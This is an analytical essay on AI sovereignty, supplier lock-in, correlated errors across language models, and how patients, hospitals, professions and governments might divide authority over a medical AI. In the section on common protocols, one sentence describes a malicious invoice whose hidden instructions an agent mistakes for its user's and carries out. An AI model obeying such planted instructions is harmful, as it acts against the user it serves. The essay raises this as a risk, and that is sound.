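In January Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that middle powers should not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (quoted in Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues' 2026 survey of government strategies). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Nolan that AI sovereignty is about a world in which "no one country can use technology to dominate the others".

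A supplier's threat to cut off service is weaker when a country has other suppliers. Suppose a country relies on one foreign government that has a 10% chance of refusing service in a given year. Adding a second supplier with the same chance of refusing, acting independently, lowers the chance of losing all access to 1%. Allies often act together, so the true figure would be higher, but even an imperfect alternative makes a refusal less harmful.

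Independent expertise also lets governments check one another's claims. In June, most foreign ministries had to choose between the accounts of the jailbreak given by the White House and Anthropic, both of which had an interest in the answer. A country with its own skilled testers could judge for itself whether a model was dangerous. Testing requires access to the model and at most a few hundred specialists, so it costs much less than training a rival to Fable.

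Using the power to cut others off may itself encourage the spread of AI. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab argues that using this power could give the United States more leverage in the short term but make its allies less dependent on it in the long term. European enthusiasm since June supports this, but the delayed budgets suggest the change will be slow.

### Duplication, racing and agreement on safety

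Separate national programmes waste money if each trains a similar model. If ten countries each spent $5 billion, they would have ten mediocre models, whereas together they could spend $50 billion on a better one and each have a copy. Some duplication is useful, because separately trained models are less likely to share a fault. But if all ten countries adapted the same Chinese model, they would pay for separate programmes and get little of this protection.

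States may also race one another. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, responded to the June order by calling AI capability "the central question for our national security and defence". A government that holds this view may cut its safety tests short when a rival is close behind. No court can impose the same rules on both governments, as a regulator can on two companies. The danger is much greater from new frontier projects, which a single Western AGI project is meant to prevent, than from programmes that run older open models in hospitals.

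An agreement to limit dangerous AI is harder to reach when more states have to accept it. If each state independently has an 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree is 64% for two states and 11% for ten. Assuming independence is pessimistic, since governments often follow one another. A limit on frontier training also needs agreement only from the states capable of breaking it.

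Middle powers could also make an agreement more likely by pressing the largest states to accept one. A speaker in BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* argues that Canada lacks the leverage to demand such rules alone and needs a coalition. Nichols (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that in November Canada joined other countries and developers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere in the Paris Call on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) affirms a shared interest in AI that is safe and "widely available to all". Many governments can evidently agree on that aim, but getting them to stop a profitable or militarily useful project would be much harder.

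### Power over citizens at home

A state can become independent of foreign AI suppliers while leaving its own citizens with less control over AI than before. Suppose Canada replaced several American services with one national model, and the tax office, schools and police all had to use it. The US government could no longer cut off Canada's AI services, but a Canadian government could decide what the model told pupils about an election or which citizens it flagged to the police.

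Private suppliers sometimes restrain governments. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the administration responded by designating the company a supply chain risk. A ministry that owned its model would not face a supplier's refusals, including those that protect citizens.

Control over private developers can have a similar effect. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of the administration secretly letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while keeping it from the Democrats. A president could also approve one company's model while delaying a competitor's, or demand changes to what a model says as a condition of releasing it. The think tank consistently criticises Trump, but it objects to any president having this power alone. In May, Loesel (2026),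 of the free-market James Madison Institute, had already criticised the administration's reported plans as arguably more intrusive than the Biden-era rule it had scrapped.

Secrecy makes such abuse easier. Under the June executive order on AI, a classified threshold determines which models the US government sees before release. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Office, which has powers under a published law to demand information and test models. A developer can challenge the AI Office for exceeding those powers, but it is hard to show that a US official has misapplied a threshold nobody outside the government can read.

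The Center for American Progress would let a president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overrule the restriction. A country that builds its own AI could add protections that a buyer of foreign services can't. It could publish the national model's weights, as Switzerland has done, and guarantee universities, newspapers and opposition parties computing time that ministers couldn't withdraw. That guarantee would leave the government with fewer chips in an emergency, which some ministers would see as a reason to refuse it.

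## Dependence on one supplier and on one model

A ministry can have several AI suppliers to choose from and still be less independent than it looks. Moving its records and retraining its staff may cost so much that it stays with a supplier it dislikes. If it uses several suppliers, their models may all make the same mistake. In both cases, AI appears to be spread among many people and institutions, but they depend on one company or on models with the same faults.

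### What keeps customers with a supplier

Supplier lock-in means staying with a supplier because leaving costs more than the better alternative is worth. Unlike the permanent lock-in of power, it ends when a rival becomes good enough or leaving becomes cheap enough. Suppose a self-employed accountant would lose $600 by changing her AI agent. She would spend $300 worth of time teaching the new one her clients' preferences and $200 reconnecting it to her bookkeeping software, and would forfeit $100 of her annual subscription. If she plans three years ahead, and ignoring discounting, a rival has to be better by at least

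$600 ÷ 3 years = $200 a year

Her present supplier can therefore charge almost $200 a year more than an equally good rival without losing her. The planning period matters as much as the cost. If she expects a rival's lead to last only six months, that lead has to be worth $600 to her in that time to justify switching. Fast progress can discourage switching because customers expect any lead to be short.

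Of the obstacles to switching suppliers, stored memory grows most with use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that a user's chat history, and the personalisation built on it, are hard to move between providers. Integrations also make switching harder. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), suppliers use different formats for letting a model operate other software, so developers have to write adapters when they move. Many suppliers also store customers' documents in searchable databases that are expensive to export. Switching can therefore become harder even while the price of using a model falls.

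Staff habits also contribute to dependence. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed 100 trillion tokens of use, finds that the first model to solve a real problem tends to keep its users because they build their routines around it. Cloud providers tie customers down with discounts for committing to spend a certain amount over several years. A company that already keeps its records with one cloud provider also has a reason to use the models available there. If a company has tuned a supplier's closed model on its own examples, it usually can't take the tuned model with it and has to repeat the tuning and testing elsewhere. It could move a tuned open-weight model to another machine.

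### How often customers switch

Businesses seldom drop an AI supplier. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of enterprise teams changed suppliers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier. Market shares still shifted substantially, because companies add suppliers more often than they replace them. Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%.

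*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also found Anthropic gaining quickly. Of the companies surveyed, 78% used OpenAI's models in production and 44% used Anthropic's, so at least 22% used both. But the survey put OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%, twice the other estimate. It covered only 100 executives, and Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* notes.

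A company with two AI suppliers may still be unable to manage if it loses one. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that a growing share of firms use several models but that most concentrate their use on one. They think this looks more like experimentation than lasting reliance on several models. Such a firm may have tested a second model without connecting it to the systems that would have to keep running if the first became unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June.

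Switching looks much easier on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used OpenRouter data and found that new models gain users rapidly, then level off within weeks, and that applications commonly use several models at once. However, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) warns that developers come to OpenRouter because they want to be able to switch. Large companies that have tested and approved a model's connections to their systems move more slowly.

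Even on OpenRouter, closed models handled about 80% of all tokens between May and September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* attributes this premium to reliability, integration and customers' wish to avoid switching. Some customers may also need the last 10% of performance, so the price gap doesn't measure only lock-in.

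Individuals also seem to move between chatbots fairly easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 chatbot users, found that people routinely used two or three platforms. Of the Claude users who answered the question about switching, 31% had switched to it from another main chatbot. The sample was small, its members were technically minded, and the survey came before Meta and OpenAI launched their personal agents, which are harder to replace than a chatbot once they have learned a user's habits.

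### Making it cheaper to leave

**Data portability.** Since 2018, European data protection law has given people the right to receive, in machine-readable form, the personal data they provided to a company and to pass it to another. If the accountant could move everything her agent had learned, she would save $300, and a rival would need to be only $100 a year better. But under regulators' guidance, the right does not cover what a company has inferred about someone, and much of an AI agent's memory consists of inferences. A new agent could read her old conversations and draw its own conclusions, though probably not the same ones. Portability also creates a security risk, because a thief who got into her account could download years of information about her clients in a single file.

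**Common protocols.** In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft adopted it the following year. If the accountant's bookkeeping software supports MCP, any compatible agent can use it, which saves much of the $200 she would have spent on reconnecting. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* cautions that the saving is limited to these connections, because each supplier still has its own system for signing in and choosing models. Each connection also gives attackers another way in. A malicious invoice could contain hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for the accountant's own, and its connections might let it carry them out.

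Companies can also put a gateway between their software and the models, so that they can switch suppliers by changing a setting. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models how AI suppliers could disadvantage the application developers who depend on them. It finds that suppliers have less incentive to do so where such gateways work well. But the company then depends on the gateway, whose operator may see every request.

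The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers leave. A provider can demand no more than two months' notice and normally has 30 days to complete the move. From January 12, 2027, it may not charge for the switch, including for transferring the data out. Google, Amazon and Microsoft had already dropped their exit fees in early 2024. These fees were only part of the cost of leaving. Providers can still offer discounts for long commitments, and a customer that built its software around one provider's tools still has to rewrite it. Moving also creates a second copy of the data, so the old and new providers both have to protect it until the old one deletes its copy.

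Developers can sometimes make their product work with a service whose owner objects, a practice known as adversarial interoperability. For example, an agent could sign in to a shop with its user's password and read the pages as a person would. Developers can do this without waiting for a new law, even if the service's owner would never agree to a common protocol. But the user has to trust the agent's maker with a password, and the shop can't easily tell a helpful agent from a thief.

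This approach has fared badly in American courts. In 2016 an appeals court ruled against Power Ventures, a start-up that let people manage several social networks in one place. The court held that the company had broken a federal computer-crime law by continuing to connect to Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though its users had agreed. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the same law over an agent that shopped for customers. The rule suggested by Kapoor and colleagues, which would require platforms to admit authorised agents, seems safer for everyone. A platform could give each agent limited credentials and cancel them if the agent misbehaved, and users would not have to share their passwords.

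### When every checker misses the same error

The ability to leave a supplier doesn't help against a mistake that all suppliers make. Suppose five institutions each use AI to check the same medical report, and each checker misses 10% of errors. If the checkers are independent, the chance that all five miss a given error is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 0.001%

If all five institutions use the same model, the chance that something gets past all of them could be as high as 10%, because whatever gets past one checker may get past the rest.

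Even a small shared weakness removes most of the protection. Suppose each checker still misses 10% of errors overall, including 2% that none of them can detect. The chance that all five miss an error is then about 2%, or 2,000 times the chance with independent checkers. A sixth checker with the same weakness would hardly help.

### Kleinberg and Raghavan's model

Algorithmic monoculture means many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Critics often compare it to planting a single crop, which can give a better harvest every year until a disease destroys the whole crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

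In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy a ranking from a vendor. The vendor's algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to either firm. A recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire, calculated with the Mallows model, a standard way of generating imperfect rankings.

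| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | $62,100 | $61,400 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $63,800 | $61,800 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, they get $61,800 each, less than the $62,100 they would each have had without the vendor. The firm that chooses second suffers because it has to take the next person in the shared ranking, whereas a separate ranking would give it a chance to spot someone the algorithm had ranked too low.

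Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the recruiters are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the firm that chooses first uses a less accurate ranking. The result doesn't apply to every algorithm. An algorithm that put the best candidate first 72% of the time would give each firm about $66,400, so both would gain by sharing it.

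The loss in the example is only about 0.5%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, even in the worst case, firms acting in their own interest get at least half of the best possible total. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, as long as each source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates correctly. They find this reassuring, although losing up to half would still be serious. If the sources are badly biased, there is no limit to the loss.

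### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it counts how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
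|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company shared more errors on both leaderboards. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for an institution that wants independent checkers, since it would naturally choose the most accurate models.

Random guessing is a weak comparison, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions are harder. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from both leaderboards and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some pairs of models seemed slightly less alike than chance would predict. But the only way to tell which questions are hard is to see which ones models get wrong, so if all the models share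 a weakness, the questions it affects will look hard and the method will hide the similarity it is supposed to measure. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the similarity vanished, and it reappeared as they added other companies' models. They can't tell whether the Helm models share weaknesses or get the same questions wrong because those questions are hard.

When five checkers all miss an error in a patient's report, the hospital needs to know why so it can prevent the next one, though the reason makes no difference to the patient. If the models are alike, buying a different kind should help. If the question is simply hard, the hospital needs better models or a human specialist.

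### Shared algorithms in hiring

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4.2 million real job applications to 156 employers that all used the same vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and job-specific models used the results to recommend or reject them. The vendor reused each person's results for up to 330 days, so one bad session could count against an applicant in many applications.

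Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed to get a single recommendation, which is more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation of people applying more widely, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. But even the least successful applicant in the simulation would have received a recommendation from 52 of the 495 models.

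Some of these repeated rejections may reflect real differences between applicants, since independent recruiters would also tend to reject someone who suited none of the jobs. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, in which rejections were no more clustered than chance would predict. But those applications were designed to be about equally appealing, so the experiment can't show how often separate employers agree about a weak candidate.

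Kim and colleagues tested language models for the same problem by having 20 of them rate CVs. In a simulated market, 20 firms each picked a model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. The models were not identical, but they kept excluding the same people. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen applicants at random.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that such figures make monoculture look worse than it is. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. A firm whose first choice has taken another job will move on to the next candidate, so rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all. A shared algorithm might also make discrimination easier to find, because investigators would have only one system to examine. This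 reply works well when the number of places is fixed, but it is weaker for loans or medical alerts, where an institution can turn away everyone below a certain score without having to reconsider them.

### Similar answers to open questions

Models may also limit the range of ideas that people encounter if they respond alike to requests with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. They used software to score how close the responses were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. Responses from different models scored 0.71 to 0.82 on average. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, a Chinese model and an American one both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

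Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two responses to the same request will resemble each other in topic and format. They found that 20–32% of pairs expressing quite different ideas still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original pairs did so two or three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Jiang and colleagues also collected no human responses for comparison, so their data cannot show whether people would have been more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so users can reduce the problem without waiting for developers.

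Their own results still show much repetition. When they asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 responses compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so this is close to the worst case. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) reports that earlier researchers most often attribute the repetition to post-training, when developers refine a model's behaviour after it has learned from its main body of data.

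Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied programming contest entries and found that the code had become more alike in its wording but not in its approach to the problem.

### Whether more suppliers help

The market for running language models has become much less concentrated. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculates that its Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equally sized suppliers to five. This helps reduce lock-in because customers have more suppliers to choose from, but it does much less to reduce shared errors if the suppliers' models resemble one another.

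Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested how much variety a customer could buy. They took 38 models from 20 providers and measured how differently each pair constructed its responses by compressing the two models' responses together, as one would zip a file, and checking how much space the overlap saved. Pairs that differed more on this measure shared somewhat fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. Once they controlled for this measure, differences in meaning no longer predicted fewer shared errors.

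Tieman and Markou then formed groups of five models that answered by majority vote. The most varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen without regard to variety. This reduction of about a tenth is useful, but far smaller than five independent checkers could achieve. They suspect that the 20 providers offer little real variety because they train on similar data, use similar methods and may train on one another's outputs.

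Developers could try to make models fail differently. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) proposes a training method that limits how often individually accurate models make the same error. But a supplier has little reason to give up accuracy to reduce shared errors, because the benefit goes to customers who also use a rival's model. A public buyer could pay suppliers to do this, or could fund models trained on different data, as Switzerland has done with Apertus.

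Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one that everybody shares. In principle, this could do at least as well as letting each institution use a different algorithm, though they doubt it would be practical. It would also bring back lock-in, since every institution would depend on whoever ran the combined system.

Models that behave alike are easy to swap, which makes customers less dependent on any one supplier but makes a second supplier's model less useful as a check on the first. A hospital can measure how much a second model helps by giving both models 1,000 reports that each contain a known error. If each model misses 100 errors and their misses are independent, both should miss the same error in only about 10 reports. If both miss the same 60, the second model catches only 40 of the 100 errors that the first one misses, and the hospital might do better to spend the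 money on a specialist who reads a sample of the reports without seeing either model's answer.

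## Dividing authority between the levels

A hospital that finds that its AI misses too many errors can stop using it. The body that licenses its doctors might also forbid them to rely on the AI, and the government might order the developer to take it off the market. If only one of them could act, nobody could correct its mistakes, but if each could overrule the others on everything, doctors might not know whose instructions to follow. The levels therefore need to divide authority, and each needs enough independence to keep its authority.

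Suppose a company adapts a frontier model to recommend cancer treatment and rents it to 300 hospitals. The model reads a patient's scans, biopsy results and genetic tests, and suggests surgery, drugs, radiotherapy or no treatment. Patients, doctors, hospitals and governments all have some claim to decide how hospitals use it.

### Three principles that can conflict

Subsidiarity is the principle that a decision belongs at the most local level able to deal with it. Under this principle, the patient should choose between a longer life and milder side effects, because only she knows how much she minds the side effects. The national government should make the developer protect the model's weights, because a theft could endanger people far from any one hospital.

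The difficulty is that the higher level often judges which level is "able". The European Union's treaties apply a version of subsidiarity to powers that the EU shares with its members. If enough national parliaments object that a proposed law breaches it, the European Commission has to review the proposal, but it can proceed with it after giving its reasons.

Separation of powers is based on distrust of decision-makers. James Madison argued in *Federalist* 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, that the people running each branch of government need both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. The Constitution divides power between the federal government and the states, and each of these governments divides its share among branches.

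This can conflict with subsidiarity. If several patients die after following the cancer model's advice, the hospital is the most local body able to investigate. But it chose the model and may be sued, so it has a motive to find nothing wrong.

A third approach gives several bodies authority over the same matter. Alexis de Tocqueville, who toured the United States in the 1830s, was struck by how many associations Americans formed. Chalmers's essay for the Cosmos Institute draws on him to argue that a decentralised community can still be unfree, because neighbours can press one another to conform. It also argues that people who belong to many associations, each with a limited purpose, can appeal from one authority to another. Polycentric governance similarly has several centres of authority with overlapping scope, none of which commands the rest. For example, a patient whose hospital dismissed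 her complaint could take it to a patients' group, the licensing body or a court.

Overlap also lets people compare rules. One region's licensing body could make doctors write down their own opinion before they see the model's, while another could let them see the model's first. After a year, both would know more about which rule catches more mistakes. But a doctor who answers to two bodies may receive contradictory instructions. Subsidiarity tries to avoid this by finding one right level for each decision.

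### Who decides about the cancer model

The table shows one reasonable way to divide authority. Each decision has one holder, which the others can challenge but not simply replace.

| Holder | Decisions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Whether to accept a treatment, and whether the developer may train on her records | She lives with the result |
| Patients' group | Which side effects hospitals should track, and when to demand a review | It can see patterns across hundreds of members |
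| Hospital | Whether to rent the model, for which cancers, and when to suspend it | It knows its own staff, equipment and results |
| Licensing body | What doctors must check before following a recommendation | It can compare hospitals and discipline doctors |
| National government | What evidence the developer needs before selling the model, and how it must protect the weights | A fault or theft could affect every hospital at once |

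Whoever holds a decision can lose it in practice without any change in the law. If a health insurer pays only for the treatment the model recommends, most patients can't afford to choose another. A patients' group that depends on grants from the developer may be slow to demand a review, and a hospital whose doctors are out of practice at making these decisions can't easily suspend the model. Under Madison's test, the group needs its own income and a right to see the hospital's results, and the hospital needs a workable alternative to the model.

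### Professional bodies, insurers and buyers

Chalmers would let institutions in each field make most decisions about how people use AI. The argument resembles Hayek's, but it concerns knowledge that people produce by using AI, not just knowledge they already hold. Oncologists, for example, learn about cancer AI by using it with patients, so a central regulator can't have that knowledge in advance.

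These institutions can already act on that knowledge without new legislation. A licensing body can refuse to certify practices that use tools its members consider unsafe. A malpractice insurer can charge doctors more if they ignore professional norms, and a public buyer can reject a system that falls short of a professional standard. National governments, alone or together, would handle the few problems that no profession can, such as securing frontier models' weights and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

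An insurer could have considerable influence. If it added $5,000 a year to the premium of every oncologist who followed the model without recording a reason, a hospital with 40 oncologists could save $200,000 a year by making them all record their reasons. But an insurer cares about harm that leads to claims, so it would have no reason to object if the model slightly shortened many patients' lives and nobody noticed.

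Chalmers's list of governing institutions includes medical bodies, universities, industry associations and open-source communities, but not patients. This is odd, because the essay relies on Ostrom's finding that shared resources last when the people who bear the consequences make the rules, and cancer patients suffer more from a bad recommendation than oncologists do. Chalmers also doesn't assign anyone to settle disputes between institutions, such as an insurer and a licensing body, despite praising the Valencia water tribunal for settling disputes among farmers.

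### AI as a fourth actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a more formal scheme that treats some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system counts as an actor when others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily override it. The cancer model would qualify if hospitals had reorganised their clinics around it and doctors nearly always followed its recommendations. Calling a system an actor doesn't mean that it is conscious or should have legal rights.

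Such systems are singled out because their authority is borrowed. A model can't win back trust after a terrible mistake by explaining it, apologising and changing the rules, as a hospital director can, so people have to build ways to challenge and correct it. Like Madison, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would divide power between local and central bodies.

- **Local checks.** Communities could refuse to let an AI system operate in their area. People could override it in high-stakes decisions, and its authority would expire unless someone renewed it. Open-source, public and private developers would compete.
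- **Central checks.** Those who deploy AI would have a legal duty to the people it affects. Independent bodies could demand documents and impose penalties. Some decisions, such as criminal sentences and asylum claims, could be closed to AI altogether, and the state would provide public AI infrastructure.

This proposal gives ordinary people more power than Chalmers's does and relies much more on new law. It also lets central bodies take over some decisions while AI is advancing dangerously fast and return them when the rules become too rigid. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues suggest indicators that could trigger such a shift, including market concentration and the collapse of public trust, but they don't settle who would assess them and order the change. That is a serious gap, because a central body that decides when the emergency is over has a motive to prolong it.

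They also leave open who should answer for harm, and warn of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. To avoid this, they propose keeping the central bodies small and powerful and letting the local ones act quickly. But a small, powerful central body is easier for one party or company to capture.

### The Foresight scenario

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes a scenario in which the world is shaped by d/acc, the programme of decentralised defensive technology. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote it and a companion scenario about AI tools with limited autonomy after interviewing people including Vitalik Buterin. Both scenarios look ahead to 2035, and the institute presents them as starting points for criticism rather than predictions or endorsements.

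The d/acc scenario relies on bottom-up coordination, technology that protects privacy, and local systems that can survive a failure elsewhere. A reader discussing the Foresight Institute project quoted passages about solar panels and batteries that normally trade power with the grid but can disconnect and run alone when it fails. A hospital could similarly rent the best cancer model and keep a weaker open-weight one on its own machines as a backup.

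The scenario focuses on what communities can do for themselves, and its published summary names nobody to settle their disputes or recall a faulty model that thousands of them run. It does identify a problem called "Resilience Inequality", in which poor communities can't afford the good backup systems that rich ones can. A large city hospital could pay engineers to test its spare model every month, while a small rural hospital might never have switched its spare on. A national government is the obvious candidate to pay for the rural hospital's backup.

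### When two holders disagree

Suppose a patients' group surveys 600 members with the same cancer. Among those whose hospitals use the model, 30% stopped treatment early because of side effects, compared with 18% of the others. The group concludes that the model recommends harsh drugs too readily. The hospital replies that its patients are living longer and that people who had a bad time are more likely to answer surveys, and both the group and the hospital could be right.

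Under the division in the table, the dispute would go through several stages.

1. The group demands a review, and the hospital has 30 days to publish its own figures. Doctors tell new patients about the dispute, and any patient can ask for a decision made without the model.
2. If the group isn't satisfied, the licensing body compares records from all 300 hospitals. It might find that doctors seldom mention milder drugs, and require them to do so.
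3. If the fault lies in what the company trained the model to maximise, the licensing body can't repair it. The national regulator can order the company to retrain the model or stop selling it for this cancer.
4. Either side can ask a court whether one of these bodies exceeded its powers.

The third stage matters because users can find some faults that they can't fix. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a widely used American healthcare algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used past spending as a measure of medical need, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients. A hospital could have stopped using the algorithm, but fixing it required a redesign.

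A disagreement between a patient and her hospital is simpler. She can refuse any treatment, but she can't make a doctor give her one that the doctor thinks will harm her. She can seek a second opinion at another hospital, but if that hospital rents the same model, its opinion may add little. She should therefore be able to find out which model each hospital uses.

If the government approves the model but the hospital doesn't trust it, the hospital can refuse to rent it. If the government bans the model but the hospital wants to keep it, the ban should normally prevail, because the regulator can see failures at the other 299 hospitals. The hospital would still need a quick appeal, since regulators can be wrong.

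### When the developer withdraws the model

Suppose the company announces that it will switch the cancer model off in 90 days because it is losing money. Patients who already have a treatment plan can mostly continue with it. But some will later need a new decision, for instance when a tumour stops responding to a drug. The hospital will then need to know why the model chose that drug, and have doctors who can choose another without the model.

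Every check in Chalmers's proposal is a power to refuse something. A licensing body can reject a model, an insurer can make it expensive and a buyer can choose another, but none of them can make a company keep running it. A hospital could negotiate a notice period in its contract. It could also ask the company to leave a copy of the weights with a third party, which would release them if the company stopped the service.

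Giving 300 hospitals the weights of an adapted frontier model would create 300 places where thieves could steal them. A public computing centre could instead run a single copy for all the hospitals. The national government would be a sensible choice to run the centre, since it already has to consider both patient care and the risk of theft.

The right response also depends on why the model was withdrawn. If the company has gone bankrupt, the public centre should take over at once. If a regulator has found that the model recommends fatal doses, nobody should run the copy. If a government orders a withdrawal for reasons unrelated to cancer, as the US government did when it cut off Fable 5 in June, hospitals need a way to ask for an exemption before their patients' next appointments. Expiry dates, which *The Digital Gorilla* recommends, could also cause a model that works well to be withdrawn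 because a committee was late to renew it.

### Too many vetoes

Giving several bodies a veto blocks more harmful systems but also more useful ones. Suppose four bodies assess each medical AI. Each body rejects 10% of useful systems and approves 20% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Useful systems approved | Harmful systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 90% | 20% |
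| All four must approve | 66% | 0.2% |
| Any three must approve | 95% | 2.7% |

Requiring all four bodies to agree blocks about a third of useful systems. If a blocked cancer model would have saved lives, patients die because of the veto, though nobody can identify them. Requiring three approvals blocks fewer useful systems and lets through fewer harmful ones than relying on a single body. That advantage would shrink if all four relied on the same test results. Three medical bodies could also outvote the only one that understood computer security.

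Another solution is to limit the scope of each refusal. If the 300 hospitals decide separately and 10% wrongly reject the model, 270 still use it, and the other 30 can look at the results and change their minds. The local veto in *The Digital Gorilla* has this advantage because it covers only one area. Refusals should bind everyone only when the harm would spread beyond those who chose to take the risk, as it would if someone stole the model's weights.

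### Professions that protect themselves

Professional bodies may also reject a system because it threatens their members' income. For example, a cancer specialists' body could require two specialists to approve every recommendation a model makes, and call this a safety rule. The rule might improve safety if specialists catch many of the model's errors. But it would also guarantee them work, and hospitals with few specialists might have to stop using the model.

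American law already deals with a version of this problem. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop offering teeth whitening. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of the profession has no immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervises it. The ruling largely fits the division of authority proposed here, in which the profession can keep making rules about its own field, but someone without a stake in the fees must be able to review them.

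Adding patients and independent statisticians to the licensing body would help, as would requiring it to publish evidence for each restriction. The body could also set standards for results instead of reserving tasks for specialists. If it required every clinic to keep serious prescribing errors below 1 in 1,000, a rural clinic could meet the standard with one specialist and a good model.

### Who answers for a mistake

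When many bodies share authority, each can blame another. Suppose the cancer model recommends the wrong drug and a patient suffers permanent nerve damage. The doctor followed the licensing body's rules, the hospital rented a model the government had approved, and the company had warned that doctors should check every recommendation.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report a similar case in Britain, where an automated system at the Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Claimants had no meaningful way to contest the flags, because the staff they dealt with relied on the same opaque outputs.

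Legislators could make the hospital pay whether or not it was careless, and let it recover the money from the company if the model was at fault. The patient would know whom to sue, and the hospital would have a reason to choose its models carefully, though a small hospital might stop using AI. A no-fault fund would probably pay patients faster but give hospitals less reason to be careful, unless hospitals that made more errors had to contribute more. *The Digital Gorilla* mentions both approaches without choosing between them.

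Authority can overlap while responsibility stays clear. In the experiments with teams of AI agents building sepsis software, the most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety. A hospital could likewise name one doctor who is responsible for each treatment decision and one manager who can suspend the model, while other bodies keep the right to challenge both.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

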